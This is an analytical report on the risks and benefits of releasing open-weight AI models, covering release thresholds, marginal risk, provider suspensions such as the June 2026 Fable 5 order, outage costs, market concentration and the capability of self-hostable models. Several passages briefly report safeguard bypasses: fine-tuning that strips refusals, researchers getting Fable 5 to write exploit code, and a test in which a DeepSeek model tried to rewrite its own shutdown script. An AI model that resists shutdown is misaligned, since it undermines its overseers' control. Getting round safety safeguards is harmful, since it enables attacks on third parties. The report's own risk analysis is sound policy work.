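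Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. The filters and monitoring run on the provider's servers, so they don't come with the download. The downloaded model still has its trained refusals, but further training can remove them, and attempts to prevent this have had limited success. An attacker doesn't need the skill to remove the refusals. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that one professional team can strip a model's safeguards and post the result for ordinary users to download.

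The developer of an open-weight model also cannot see what people do with their copies, whereas a provider that notices a customer planning a crime can close the account.

The argument also depends on models being capable of serious harm. Seger and colleagues thought in 2023 that models had arguably not yet reached the level needed for the most extreme risks, such as help with biological weapons or attacks on critical infrastructure. According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, developers and government risk teams now treat a major cyber, biological or chemical attack made possible by AI as a credible concern. People can reasonably disagree about how likely such an attack is. But if a published model did make one possible, everyone would be exposed, including people who had never used the model, even if the developer had meant it for researchers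 and charities.

A mistaken release is hard to correct because published weights can't be recalled, though this doesn't show that any given release is harmful. A developer can publish withheld weights later, so waiting keeps both options open. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a release brings one unit of benefit a year and has a 2 per cent chance of causing 100 units of harm, which is an expected harm of 2 units. A six-month delay gives up half a unit of benefit, so it is worthwhile if testing in those months has better than a one-in-four chance of catching a dangerous model. If nobody uses the time to test the model or strengthen defences, the delay mostly postpones both the benefit and the harm.

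### Thresholds and staged release

Few people who make this argument want to end open release. Seger and colleagues say some highly capable models will be too risky to publish "at least initially", but might become safe once society is better defended. In *Our position on open-weights models* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes that his company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and calls those without dangerous capabilities a public good. Tse and colleagues recommend only light measures, such as a simplified evaluation, for models well below the frontier.

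The usual proposal is a capability threshold above which developers must do more than they do now when they publish a model. Tse and colleagues sort models into green, yellow and red zones. Developers can publish green models in full, should restrict yellow ones or release them in stages, and should suspend the release of red ones. They want the thresholds to be lower for open-weight models than for closed ones, because a closed model's safeguards reduce some of the risk. They also want developers to judge an open-weight model by the most dangerous version that a well-resourced attacker could make from it.

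In December 2026, DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its models, set safety conditions for releasing the most capable ones. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes a policy of rating each model separately on cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

| The model's capability in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing weights |
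|---|---|
| Below the strongest open-weight model | The standard assessment |
| Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | A check against DeepSeek's red lines, measures to reduce the risk, and approval by its ethics committee |
| At or above the frontier | Documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin below the red lines, and the committee's approval |

DeepSeek says it will test every model it considers for open release with the safeguards of its hosted service removed. Those safeguards can make a large difference. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports an outside test in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 12 per cent of the time with the provider's filters on and 40 per cent with them off.

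Staged release means giving a model to progressively larger groups, so that people can find problems before the weights are public. Z.ai had vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 first, then opened wider access through its API, and published the weights last. The delay between announcing a model and releasing its weights varies greatly. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, counts 264 days for the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-2, announced in 2019, and eleven days for Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026.

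The argument for limiting release is harder to dismiss when it comes from companies that publish weights than from a company like Anthropic, which could easily be suspected of wanting to hold back its competitors. Z.ai, which publishes weights, co-wrote the framework by Tse and colleagues. But these companies also sell hosted access, and would earn more from a model that customers couldn't download. Their promises are also voluntary. ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, and does not commit to publishing its full safety analysis. According to the Chinese news site 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), the policy document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website by the day after publication.

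### What a release adds

The main reply is that releasing a dangerous model may add little danger. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue that a release should be judged by its marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. Withholding this year's model, for example, does not prevent damage that a criminal could also do with last year's.

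*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the framework's six steps in order. The harm in question might be criminals breaking into small organisations through flaws in outdated software.

1. **Specify the threat.** The attackers are moderately skilled criminals who want a ransom. They would use the model to find flaws and write the code to exploit them.
2. **Assess the existing risk.** Criminals already break into such organisations without open-weight models. They may also get help from closed models if they can get past the safeguards.
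3. **Assess the existing defences.** These include software updates, backups kept offline, and login checks that need more than a password. Closed models add the provider's monitoring.
4. **Estimate what the release adds.** The new model has to be compared with the best weights already public and with what criminals can get from closed models.
5. **Ask how hard the added risk is to defend against.** The same model can help defenders find flaws, but a fix protects a clinic only once someone installs it, and a clinic with no technical staff may take months.
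6. **State the uncertainties.** Nobody knows how many criminals would attack only if a capable model were free to download, or how well test scores predict real break-ins.

The fourth step is easy to get wrong. In October 2026, Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model trained with cyber-related data removed. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that it scored 81.0 per cent on the company's test of finding and exploiting flaws, while a similar version without the precautions scored 90.5. The 9.5-point difference measures the effect of the precautions, not the marginal risk, because criminals could never download the other version. K3.1 Pro still beat its predecessor, so its release probably added some risk. The amount depends on whether any other public model was already as good.

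Kapoor and colleagues found that existing research was not good enough to characterise the marginal risk of cyberattacks and biological weapons. This finding is as consistent with a high risk that nobody has measured as with a low one, though it is sometimes taken as evidence that the risk is low.

Before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI trained test versions of them to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that these versions were still less capable than o3, a closed model that the company had rated below its "high" risk level.

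### Small additions and available substitutes

Judging releases by their marginal risk has a weakness, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose every release raises the risk by 5 per cent over what is already public. No single release looks alarming, but after fifteen the risk has doubled. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the same warning in general terms. Competition makes this worse. If two companies are about to publish equally capable models, each can truthfully say that its release adds almost no risk, since the other's is coming anyway.

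DeepSeek's lowest tier requires only the standard assessment for a model weaker than the strongest open-weight model, so one reckless release by another company would loosen the rule for every model below it. Fixed red lines partly address this because they don't move when a competitor releases a model. Tse and colleagues also want developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend calls for a different threshold.

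Restricting the release of a model's weights achieves little if equally capable weights are already public. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, so they would remain available even if an American company withheld its own weights. He also cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that in July 2026 leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capability. Withholding weights may therefore delay public access to a capability by only a few months, unless the companies close behind withhold theirs too.

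Commey asks who would be delayed during those months. In Commey's mathematical model, each group that lacks access finds a substitute at a rate of λ per year, for example by stealing weights or using a foreign model. The chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). This is also the share of the AI model's usefulness that an immediate release would add for that group at that point. With Commey's baseline rates, the share after one year is 39 per cent for sophisticated attackers (λ = 0.95) and 50 per cent for defenders (λ = 0.70), so release would help defenders more if both groups find the AI model equally useful. But it would help opportunistic attackers most, because they have almost no other way to get a comparable model.

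The rates are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Commey also ran the model with 2,048 combinations of inputs. Publishing weights with default safeguards came out best in 44 per cent of them, giving selected defenders early access in 31 per cent, keeping access controlled in 18 per cent, and publishing with minimal restrictions in 7 per cent. These percentages are not the probabilities that each policy is right. When Commey allowed a wider range of inputs, controlled access did almost as well as publishing with default safeguards.

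In the same model, if defenders take three months on average to put protections in place and sophisticated attackers take about a year to find a substitute, an eleven-day head start gives a defender an 11 per cent chance of being protected before attackers have the capability. A 264-day head start raises the chance to 79 per cent. A delay of a week or two may be long enough to catch an obvious flaw in the AI model, but it gives a hospital little time to fix its own systems.

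### Whether a threshold would spare small organisations

For now, a release threshold aimed at frontier models would probably not affect most models that a small organisation can run on its own hardware, because even the best models that fit on one GPU are far less capable than the leading ones.

This could change, depending on how the threshold works. A relative threshold, like the boundary of DeepSeek's lowest tier, rises as the best models improve, so it would continue to exempt small models that stay behind them, even if those small models had become dangerous. A fixed threshold deals with that danger, but small models will eventually reach it if they keep improving.

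Small models can already come close to the frontier in knowledge relevant to biological weapons. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge. gpt-oss-120b runs on a single 80 GB GPU, which a small organisation can rent. OpenAI could publish it because the closed model was also below the level of capability the company considers dangerous. If frontier models move well past that level, a small model that is only slightly behind them will exceed it too.

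Developers might avoid the problem by removing dangerous knowledge from a model while leaving the rest. A charity that uses a model to draft letters and summarise meetings doesn't need it to know virology. Tencent says it limited the cybersecurity data for its Hy4 model to defensive material (Reuters, *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*, 2026). Removing dangerous knowledge is probably easier for biology than for hacking, which draws on the same skills as ordinary programming. A small software firm might also find the restricted model less useful for finding security holes in its own code.

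Organisations that use the biggest open-weight models through hosted services would lose more from such a limit. If DeepSeek kept a frontier model on its own servers, these organisations could buy access only from DeepSeek and could not switch to another host. A delay of a few months would matter little to most of them, since they could use the previous model in the meantime. A permanent limit on capability would harm them more, because closed models would keep improving while the best downloadable ones stayed below that limit.

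## How real the risk of depending on a large provider is

Keeping capable weights from the public would hurt small organisations most if they need those weights as protection against their providers. That need depends on how often providers fail their customers and how much harm the failures do. The most striking case so far came in June 2026, when a US government order led Anthropic to switch off its best models for all customers worldwide.

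### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then got around Fable 5's safeguards. They prompted it to identify several software flaws, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one.

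After the government learned of Amazon's findings, Anthropic received an export-control order at 5.21 pm Eastern time on Friday, June 12. The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, from using either model, wherever they lived. The letter gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

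Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that customers all share one cloud service, which made it impractical to block only some of them. Anthropic therefore switched both models off for everybody. A charity in Ohio staffed entirely by US citizens lost access along with one in Nairobi, although the order was aimed only at foreign nationals.

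Anthropic thought the order was a mistake. It later found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration. The company has an interest in playing down the danger. But if it is right, customers can lose a model for reasons that have little to do with how dangerous the model is, which makes such losses very hard to predict.

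On June 26 the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own platforms on July 1, 19 days after the order. Customers who bought it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud waited a little longer.

The model they got back behaved differently. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests, and it blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases. It also flagged harmless coding requests more often than before and passed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, an article from the online teaching company DeepLearning.AI, reports complaints that Fable 5 now refused basic biology questions.

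The case is less alarming than it sounds, because Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available throughout. An office using Opus 4.8 on June 8 could still use it on June 13. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so hardly anyone could have rebuilt their work around it. The customers most exposed were probably those whose software adopted the newest model automatically. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide for affected companies, advised them to find and reroute any system that still called the suspended models. The case still shows that a government can make a provider withdraw models from customers worldwide within hours.

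The US government could restrict access to a frontier model again. Greenberg Traurig calls the June order the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model, and the government remains interested in who gets access. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that it also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. In August it finalised an unpublished "voluntary framework" for frontier developers. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), considers the framework voluntary in name only and sees the June order as an implicit threat to every future frontier model.

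If the government mostly intervenes before a model's release, customers will suffer less. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 more widely in July, and the wait interrupted nobody's work because customers hadn't built anything on a model they couldn't yet use. Other governments are still worried. Lumenova AI's *A Preview of Everyone’s Problem* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that the UK Cabinet Office ordered an urgent assessment of what losing frontier models would cost British consumers and businesses.

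### Outages and other failures

Technical outages are far more common. Late on June 9, 2025, a routine operating system update disconnected many of OpenAI's cloud-hosted GPU servers from the network. OpenAI took more than 15 hours to restore everything. At the worst point, about 35 per cent of ChatGPT requests and about 25 per cent of API requests failed. The worst six hours ran from 2 am to 8 am in California, or 10 am to 4 pm in London. A British charity would have had trouble for most of its working day, although most requests still went through. OpenAI (2026) reports that another incident, on June 2, 2026, lasted just over two hours.

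Anthropic (2026) publishes a running record of its uptime. On August 26, 2026, it reported that its API had been up 99.46 per cent of the time over the previous 90 days, a loss of about 12 hours. The claude.ai website, which a small office would be more likely to use, lost about 14 hours. The 90-day losses reported on June 10 were higher, at about 18 hours for the API and 25 for the website. If outages came at random times, an office open 40 hours a week would have had between three and six hours of website trouble in three months. The real figure may be higher, since systems tend to be under most strain during working hours.

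Uptime figures leave out the sort of loss that Fable 5's users suffered. The 90 days before August 26 include the whole 19-day suspension, and if Anthropic had counted it as downtime, the API's uptime could not have exceeded 79 per cent. A customer can use the published figure to judge the risk of technical faults, but not the risk that a model will be withdrawn.

A single fault often affects several products. On November 13, 2026, Anthropic reported trouble with claude.ai, the API and its coding tool at the same time, for about two and a half hours. An API account is therefore a poor backup for a subscription from the same company. On November 12 and 13, the tools that connect Claude to Microsoft 365 email and calendars failed for over 24 hours because of a fault at Microsoft. An assistant running on a charity's own server would probably have had trouble reading those mailboxes too.

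Providers also retire models. In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it introduced GPT-5, then restored it for paying users within days after many of them complained. API customers kept it throughout. The replacement is usually newer and more capable, but an office that has tested its prompts on the old model has to test them again. Moving to each new model as it comes out takes similar work. Anthropic followed Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 by September and Fable 5.2 by November, so a customer that did this would have had three models to check in five months.

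Prices have mostly fallen. The OECD policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) estimates that the price of language models, adjusted for quality, fell by nearly 80 per cent between January 2024 and April 2026. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1, it kept the base price at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and cut the charge for already processed text by 75 per cent, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

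The OECD points out that cheaper tokens do not guarantee smaller bills, because agents use far more of them. Suppose a job cost $100 in early 2024. At prices 80 per cent lower, it would cost $20, but if the office gave it to an agent that used ten times as many tokens, it would cost $200. This is hardly the provider's fault, since the office chose to buy more, but the office can still come to depend on the agent.

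Quotas are a more serious worry for anyone on a fixed subscription, because a provider can reduce what the subscription includes without changing its price. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic let subscribers spend up to half of their weekly limits on it until July 7, later extended to July 12. After that, they would have to buy usage credits. The suspension was only part of the cause, because Anthropic had already announced at launch that subscriptions would cover the model for only two weeks, with credits required from June 23, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*.

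Some customers lose access while others keep it. When the government began to relax the June controls, only certain US organisations got Mythos 5 back, and a charity is unlikely to be a vetted partner. Customers can also lose a provider because of a dispute that doesn't involve them. In February 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to supply a model without guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that the Defense Department and its partners could then no longer use Anthropic's products.

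Anthropic's service still worked, but a small engineering firm with a defence contract could have had to stop using it. Running its own model would not necessarily protect such a firm, since a government can just as easily ban its contractors from using a particular open-weight model.

### How concentrated the market is

Any of these failures matters more if most organisations use the same few companies. Menlo Ventures' annual report *2025* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025) estimates that three providers have 88 per cent of US enterprise use, with Anthropic at 40 per cent, OpenAI at 27 per cent and Google at 21 per cent.

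In November 2025, Menlo and a research firm surveyed 495 AI decision-makers at US enterprises. Respondents reported what share of their AI work used each model. Menlo weighted the answers by each company's scale and checked them against published financial results, so the percentages are estimates of spending on APIs. They exclude subscriptions such as ChatGPT, which are how many small offices buy AI.

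Menlo is also an investor in Anthropic, the company it ranks first. Andreessen Horowitz's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* reports the firm's own survey, which gives OpenAI about 56 per cent of enterprise spending, roughly twice Menlo's figure. Andreessen Horowitz has invested in OpenAI, so it would be unwise to rely on either firm to say which provider leads.

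The finding that the market is concentrated is much safer, because it does not depend on which company comes first. Competition authorities often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results. The top three companies in Menlo's figures give 1,600 + 729 + 441 = 2,770, and OpenAI alone gives 3,136 in Andreessen Horowitz's. US authorities treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

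It is harder to tell whether concentration is increasing. In mid-2025 Menlo put the same three companies at 32, 25 and 20 per cent, or 77 per cent together, according to The National Law Review's *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* (2025). Their combined share was 11 points higher in Menlo's report half a year later, but that report estimated companies' spending, while the earlier one (Menlo Ventures, 2025) measured their use of each model. The difference may simply reflect higher prices for the leading models.

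Only 11 per cent of the teams in the mid-2025 survey had changed provider in the previous year. Some of the rest were no doubt satisfied, and others may have found it too much trouble to leave.

The OECD's brief counts 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. It also reports that the number of developers offering the best performance available at some price rose from two to eight over three years. Developers tend to keep such a position for only a few months. A customer who is willing to switch therefore has more good alternatives than the spending figures suggest. But nearly all the leading models come from the United States or China, and the OECD warns that countries which rely on foreign AI services are more exposed to disruptions, high prices and export controls.

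Financial regulators have similar worries. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025) was written for a scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that monitors risks to the whole financial system. It ranks eleven features of AI by how much they could worsen those risks. The difficulty of monitoring AI systems comes first. The concentration of providers comes second, because it can create single points of failure. The widespread use of similar models comes third, because it can lead many firms to take the same risks and react in the same way. Open weights would do more to reduce single points of failure than to prevent shared mistakes.

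The board followed this with ESRB's *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026), which is mainly about cyberattacks. It is dated June 25, when Fable 5 was still switched off. MFSA's *Frontier AI Models Could Strain Cyber Resilience in the Financial System*, a notice from Malta's financial regulator, adds that the EU is exposed to strategic dependency and geopolitical risk because the leading providers are outside it.

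### What a suspension would cost

A small organisation can estimate what dependence costs it:

expected loss per year = suspensions per year × (working days lost × cost per day − what a fallback saves)

Suppose, using invented figures, that a charity has ten staff whose time costs $40 an hour, and that AI saves each of them half an hour per workday. Losing the AI would cost $200 per workday. Fable 5 was off for 19 days, but only 12 were weekdays because the order arrived on a Friday evening. A suspension of the same length with no fallback would cost the charity $2,400.

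| What happens | Assumed frequency | What a fallback saves | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The newest model goes, and an older one from the same provider does 90% of its work | Once in 2 years | $2,160 | $120 |
| The whole provider goes, and the charity has no fallback | Once in 10 years | $0 | $240 |
| The whole provider goes, and the charity takes one day to switch to a reserve account that is 80% as useful | Once in 10 years | $1,760 | $64 |

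The reserve account saves this charity $176 a year, so it is worth an afternoon's work to set up. On these figures, buying a server just to guard against a suspension would make no sense. Ordinary outages cost about as much a year as the risk of suspension. At Anthropic's API uptime for the 90 days to August 26, the charity would lose 1.35 of 250 working days a year, or $270. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because staff can often do something else for an hour.

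A clinic whose booking system relies on a model to sort patients' messages might lose $5,000 a day if that model were unavailable. Its expected loss from the suspension of a whole provider would be $6,000 a year without a fallback and $1,600 with one. Dependence is a serious business risk for an organisation like this, and it might reasonably pay for a fallback that works faster than a reserve account it has never tested.

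The frequencies are the weakest part of the estimate. There has been one suspension like Fable 5's in roughly four years of commercial chatbots, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of one every 158 years to 1.4 a year. The $120 in the first row could therefore be as little as $2 or as much as $330. This range assumes a constant rate, which seems unlikely now that the US government reviews frontier models before release. The figure of once in ten years is a guess, because no large provider has withdrawn all its models from everyone for weeks.

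An average also doesn't show how bad the worst year would be. Some clinics could afford to lose $1,600 every year but would go out of business if they lost $16,000 at once.

One organisation's estimate of its own risk also leaves out concentration risk. For example, a thousand clinics might each have a one-in-ten chance of losing their AI for 12 working days in any year. If they use many unrelated suppliers, about a hundred will lose it in a typical year, and the other nine hundred can lend staff or take patients. If they all use one supplier, none will lose it in most years, but when the supplier fails, all thousand will lose it at once. Each clinic's expected loss is the same in both cases, so no clinic has a financial reason to choose a less popular supplier for the sake of the rest. Funders and governments have more reason to care about concentration risk than any single clinic does.

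### What dependence remains after self-hosting

An organisation with its own server no longer needs the provider, but it still depends on some of the provider's suppliers. *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Jackson and Hogg, 2025), a background paper for the OECD, cites estimates that NVIDIA has over 80 per cent of the market for GPUs used in AI and that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has 90 per cent of contracts for the most advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines needed to make the latest generations of chips.

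Replacing or upgrading a GPU can be hard because demand for AI chips often exceeds supply and a charity has little bargaining power with sellers. Switching from NVIDIA to another maker's chips may also mean changing software, since NVIDIA's CUDA is the industry standard for running AI on GPUs.

Organisations that rent their hardware also depend on the company that supplies it, which may be one they hoped to avoid. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have over 60 per cent of the world's cloud market. Google sells its own closed models, and Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. Jackson and Hogg list smaller firms that rent out AI hardware, including CoreWeave and Nebius, but NVIDIA has invested in CoreWeave.

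An organisation that hosts its own model will also have outages. The fault that disrupted OpenAI in June 2025 began with a routine operating-system update, and the same could happen to any server. OpenAI's engineers received an alert immediately and still needed over 15 hours to repair everything. They had many more machines to fix than a small organisation would, but also far more expertise. Anthropic's API uptime of 99.46 per cent means about 47 hours of downtime a year. A small organisation could exceed that if a disk failed while the person who looks after the server was on holiday.

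Self-hosters also depend on a few developers, most of them Chinese, for new weights. These companies can stop publishing weights, as DeepSeek's release conditions allow, and Western governments could restrict the use of Chinese models even if the developers keep publishing them.

Organisations that use open-weight models can fall behind when a leading developer slows down, as Meta did. US enterprises used its Llama models more than any other open-weight models, but by December 2025 Meta had published no major new release since Llama 4 in April. Tully and colleagues say this contributed to a fall in open models' share of enterprise use, from 19 to 11 per cent in a year. Chinese open models had only about 1 per cent, although they were popular with start-ups. Anyone could keep running Llama, but it was not improving while closed models were.

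An old copy of a model keeps working, but its answers will not reflect a benefit rule that changed after its training unless somebody puts the new rule in the prompt. The software that runs the model will still need security updates, and the software's maintainers may eventually drop support for old models. This ageing matters fairly little for routine office work, but much more for coding or for defending against attackers who have newer models.

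If every developer stopped publishing weights tomorrow, a charity with a working copy of an open-weight model would have months or years to decide what to do next, whereas Anthropic gave its customers no notice when it switched off Fable 5.

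## How capable the models are that a small group can run

A downloaded model protects an organisation only if it can do the organisation's work. Most reports compare the best open-weight model with the best closed one, but few offices could run that open-weight model. The capability gap between open and closed models affects everyone who avoids closed models, including customers of hosted open-weight services. Only groups that run a model themselves face a second gap, between the best open model and one that fits their hardware. For an office with a single GPU, this second gap is now about twice as large as the first.

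### How far open models are behind closed ones

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed models since January. It measured the lag as how much earlier a closed model had reached the same level on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The group's list of findings, *Open-weight models*, gives a lag of about three months for October 2025, so the gap had widened slightly.

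The average gap was 8 points, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. A four-month lag only means that closed models were at open models' current level four months ago, so open models won't necessarily reach today's closed level four months from now.

Mozilla made a similar estimate from tests by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR measures how long tasks take a skilled person, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Mozilla fitted trends to these results and found that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months. The length of task that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so they can handle tasks about 2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) = 1.74 times as long as open models can. By this estimate, when Anthropic's Opus 4.6 could manage 12-hour tasks, an open model could manage tasks of about seven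 hours.

A model with a 12-hour limit still fails some shorter tasks and completes some longer ones. Mozilla therefore oversimplifies when it concludes that both open and closed models will do a job of under eight hours and that neither will do one of more than twelve. The trends are also uncertain. Mozilla estimates that the length of task open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, which would put them ahead of closed models in about eleven months, but Epoch found them falling slightly further behind.

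The newest figures come from Raschka, who compared models on December 3, 2026. For each major open release, he looked up when a publicly available closed model had first matched its score on a common scale. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, the model was 64 days behind. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, because no better open model had come out in those 29 days. The lag shrinks when a strong open model comes out and then grows by a day every day, so a figure from launch day makes open models look closer to closed ones than they usually are.

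An organisation that won't use Chinese models, or isn't allowed to, has to wait longer. The best American open-weight model on Raschka's list, Amazon's Ergo, was released on December 1 and was 177 days behind. Developers may also have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

### What happened when the tests changed

On October 27, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, replaced the index behind many of these comparisons. The best open model was 3 points below the leader on the old version and 12 points below on the new one, where Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58. Scores from the two versions can't be compared. For example, GLM-5.3, whose weights haven't changed, had 48.6 on the old index in September, according to Interconnects, and has 32 on the new one.

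Part of the reason is probably that the new tests are harder. On an older test of command-line work, Kimi K3 scored 88.3 per cent and a leading closed model 88.8, and scores that high leave little room for a better model to score higher. The other likely reason is that about 60 per cent of the new index uses questions or answers that developers can't see, so they can't train on them, even by accident. Artificial Analysis doesn't separate the two effects.

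The gap also varies a great deal from one test to another:

| Test | Best open model | Best closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench 4.0) | 67%, the highest of any model | Below 67% |
| Research-level physics (CritPt v2, hard questions) | 45% | 72% |
| Scientific work by agents (Terminal-Bench-Science) | 34% | 63% |
| Expert reasoning and knowledge (HLE-Diamond) | 37% | 68% |

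Kimi K3.1 Pro scores highest among the open-weight models in every row. The results vary too much for an average to describe them well, and a software firm and a research charity could reasonably reach opposite views of the same model.

Open models seem to lag further behind closed ones on longer tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the cyberattack skills of GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. It performed like a closed model from February 2026 on narrow tasks, but like one from November 2025 on long exercises with many steps. In October, Epoch AI put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in the same field, and found a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

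### What an Elo gap means

Some tests have no right answers to count, so graders compare two pieces of work and choose the better one. The results become Elo ratings, a system that chess players use. Only the gap between two ratings matters:

share of comparisons the higher-rated model wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−gap ÷ 400))

Fable 5's 92-point lead over Kimi K3 in professional work means that graders would prefer its work about 63 per cent of the time (1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−92/400)) ≈ 0.63) and the open model's work about 37 per cent of the time. The rating doesn't measure how much better the preferred work was, or whether either piece was good enough to use.

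Open models do better in some kinds of design and coding. Mozilla reports that Kimi K3 led six of seven categories when developers compared website code without knowing which model had written it. The wide gap in searching a text of a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, comes from comparing just two models, which scored 41 and 89 per cent. Few offices need to put that much into one request, and those that do can often split the text or use ordinary search software to find the relevant pages first.

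### What fits on a small group's hardware

On the older index, Mozilla found a loss of ten points on one server and twenty-three on one GPU. Both losses are larger on the new index.

| Hardware | Model | Score | Points behind Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1.4 TB of GPU memory | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | 12 |
| One server with several large GPUs | GLM-5.3 or DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32 | 26 |
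| One GPU | Qwen3.8 27B or Nanbeige4.3-33B | 20 | 38 |
| An ordinary laptop | MiniCPM5-15B | 11 | 47 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) puts its weights at about 1.4 TB, even at 4 bits per weight. That is nearly twice the combined memory of the eight 96 GB GPUs recommended for GLM-5.2. For almost every small organisation, the practical way to use it is through a hosted service.

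The one-server row assumes that GLM-5.3 is about as large as GLM-5.2. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small closed model from Anthropic, scores 36, higher than both models in that row. Amazon's Ergo may be a better choice for a single server. Its 1.1 trillion parameters would take up about 550 GB at 4 bits each, or somewhat more in practice. By Raschka's measure, it matches Fable 5, which became available to customers in June. If a 4-bit copy keeps most of the quality, a group with one good server could run a model about as capable as the best closed model of six months earlier.

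The one-GPU models fit on an 80 GB GPU at 16 bits, without quantisation. They share a score of 20 on the Intelligence Index, but Artificial Analysis' *Nanbeige has released Nanbeige4.3-33B scoring 20 on the Intelligence Index* (2026) shows that they differ widely on individual tests. Nanbeige, made by a Chinese recruitment company, completed 30 per cent of the command-line tasks, while Alibaba's Qwen completed 6 per cent. But on AA-Briefcase, a test of knowledge work, Qwen had a rating of 1,391 and Nanbeige 1,162. By the Elo formula, Qwen would win about 79 per cent of their comparisons, so it is the better choice for most offices. The best closed model on that test had a rating of 1,812 and would beat Qwen about 92 per cent of the time.

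Even smaller models suit computers without a fast GPU. Artificial Analysis tested one of them, MiniCPM5-15B, which uses under 3 billion of its 15 billion parameters on each token. At 4 bits per parameter, its weights would take about 7.5 GB. K2 Horizon, with 36 billion parameters, scores 14 and is also quick for its size, but needs more than twice the memory.

All these scores depend on letting the model work for a long time. Qwen generated about 110,000 tokens per task on the index and Nanbeige 158,000, most of it presumably reasoning the user doesn't need to read. If an office's GPU produces 50 tokens a second for one person, a task would take 37 minutes with Qwen and 53 with Nanbeige. Staff who want an answer within a minute will have to use a lower setting and accept weaker work. Closed models have the same trade-off. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 58 at its highest effort setting and 35 at its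 lowest, which is only three points above GLM-5.3 at full effort.

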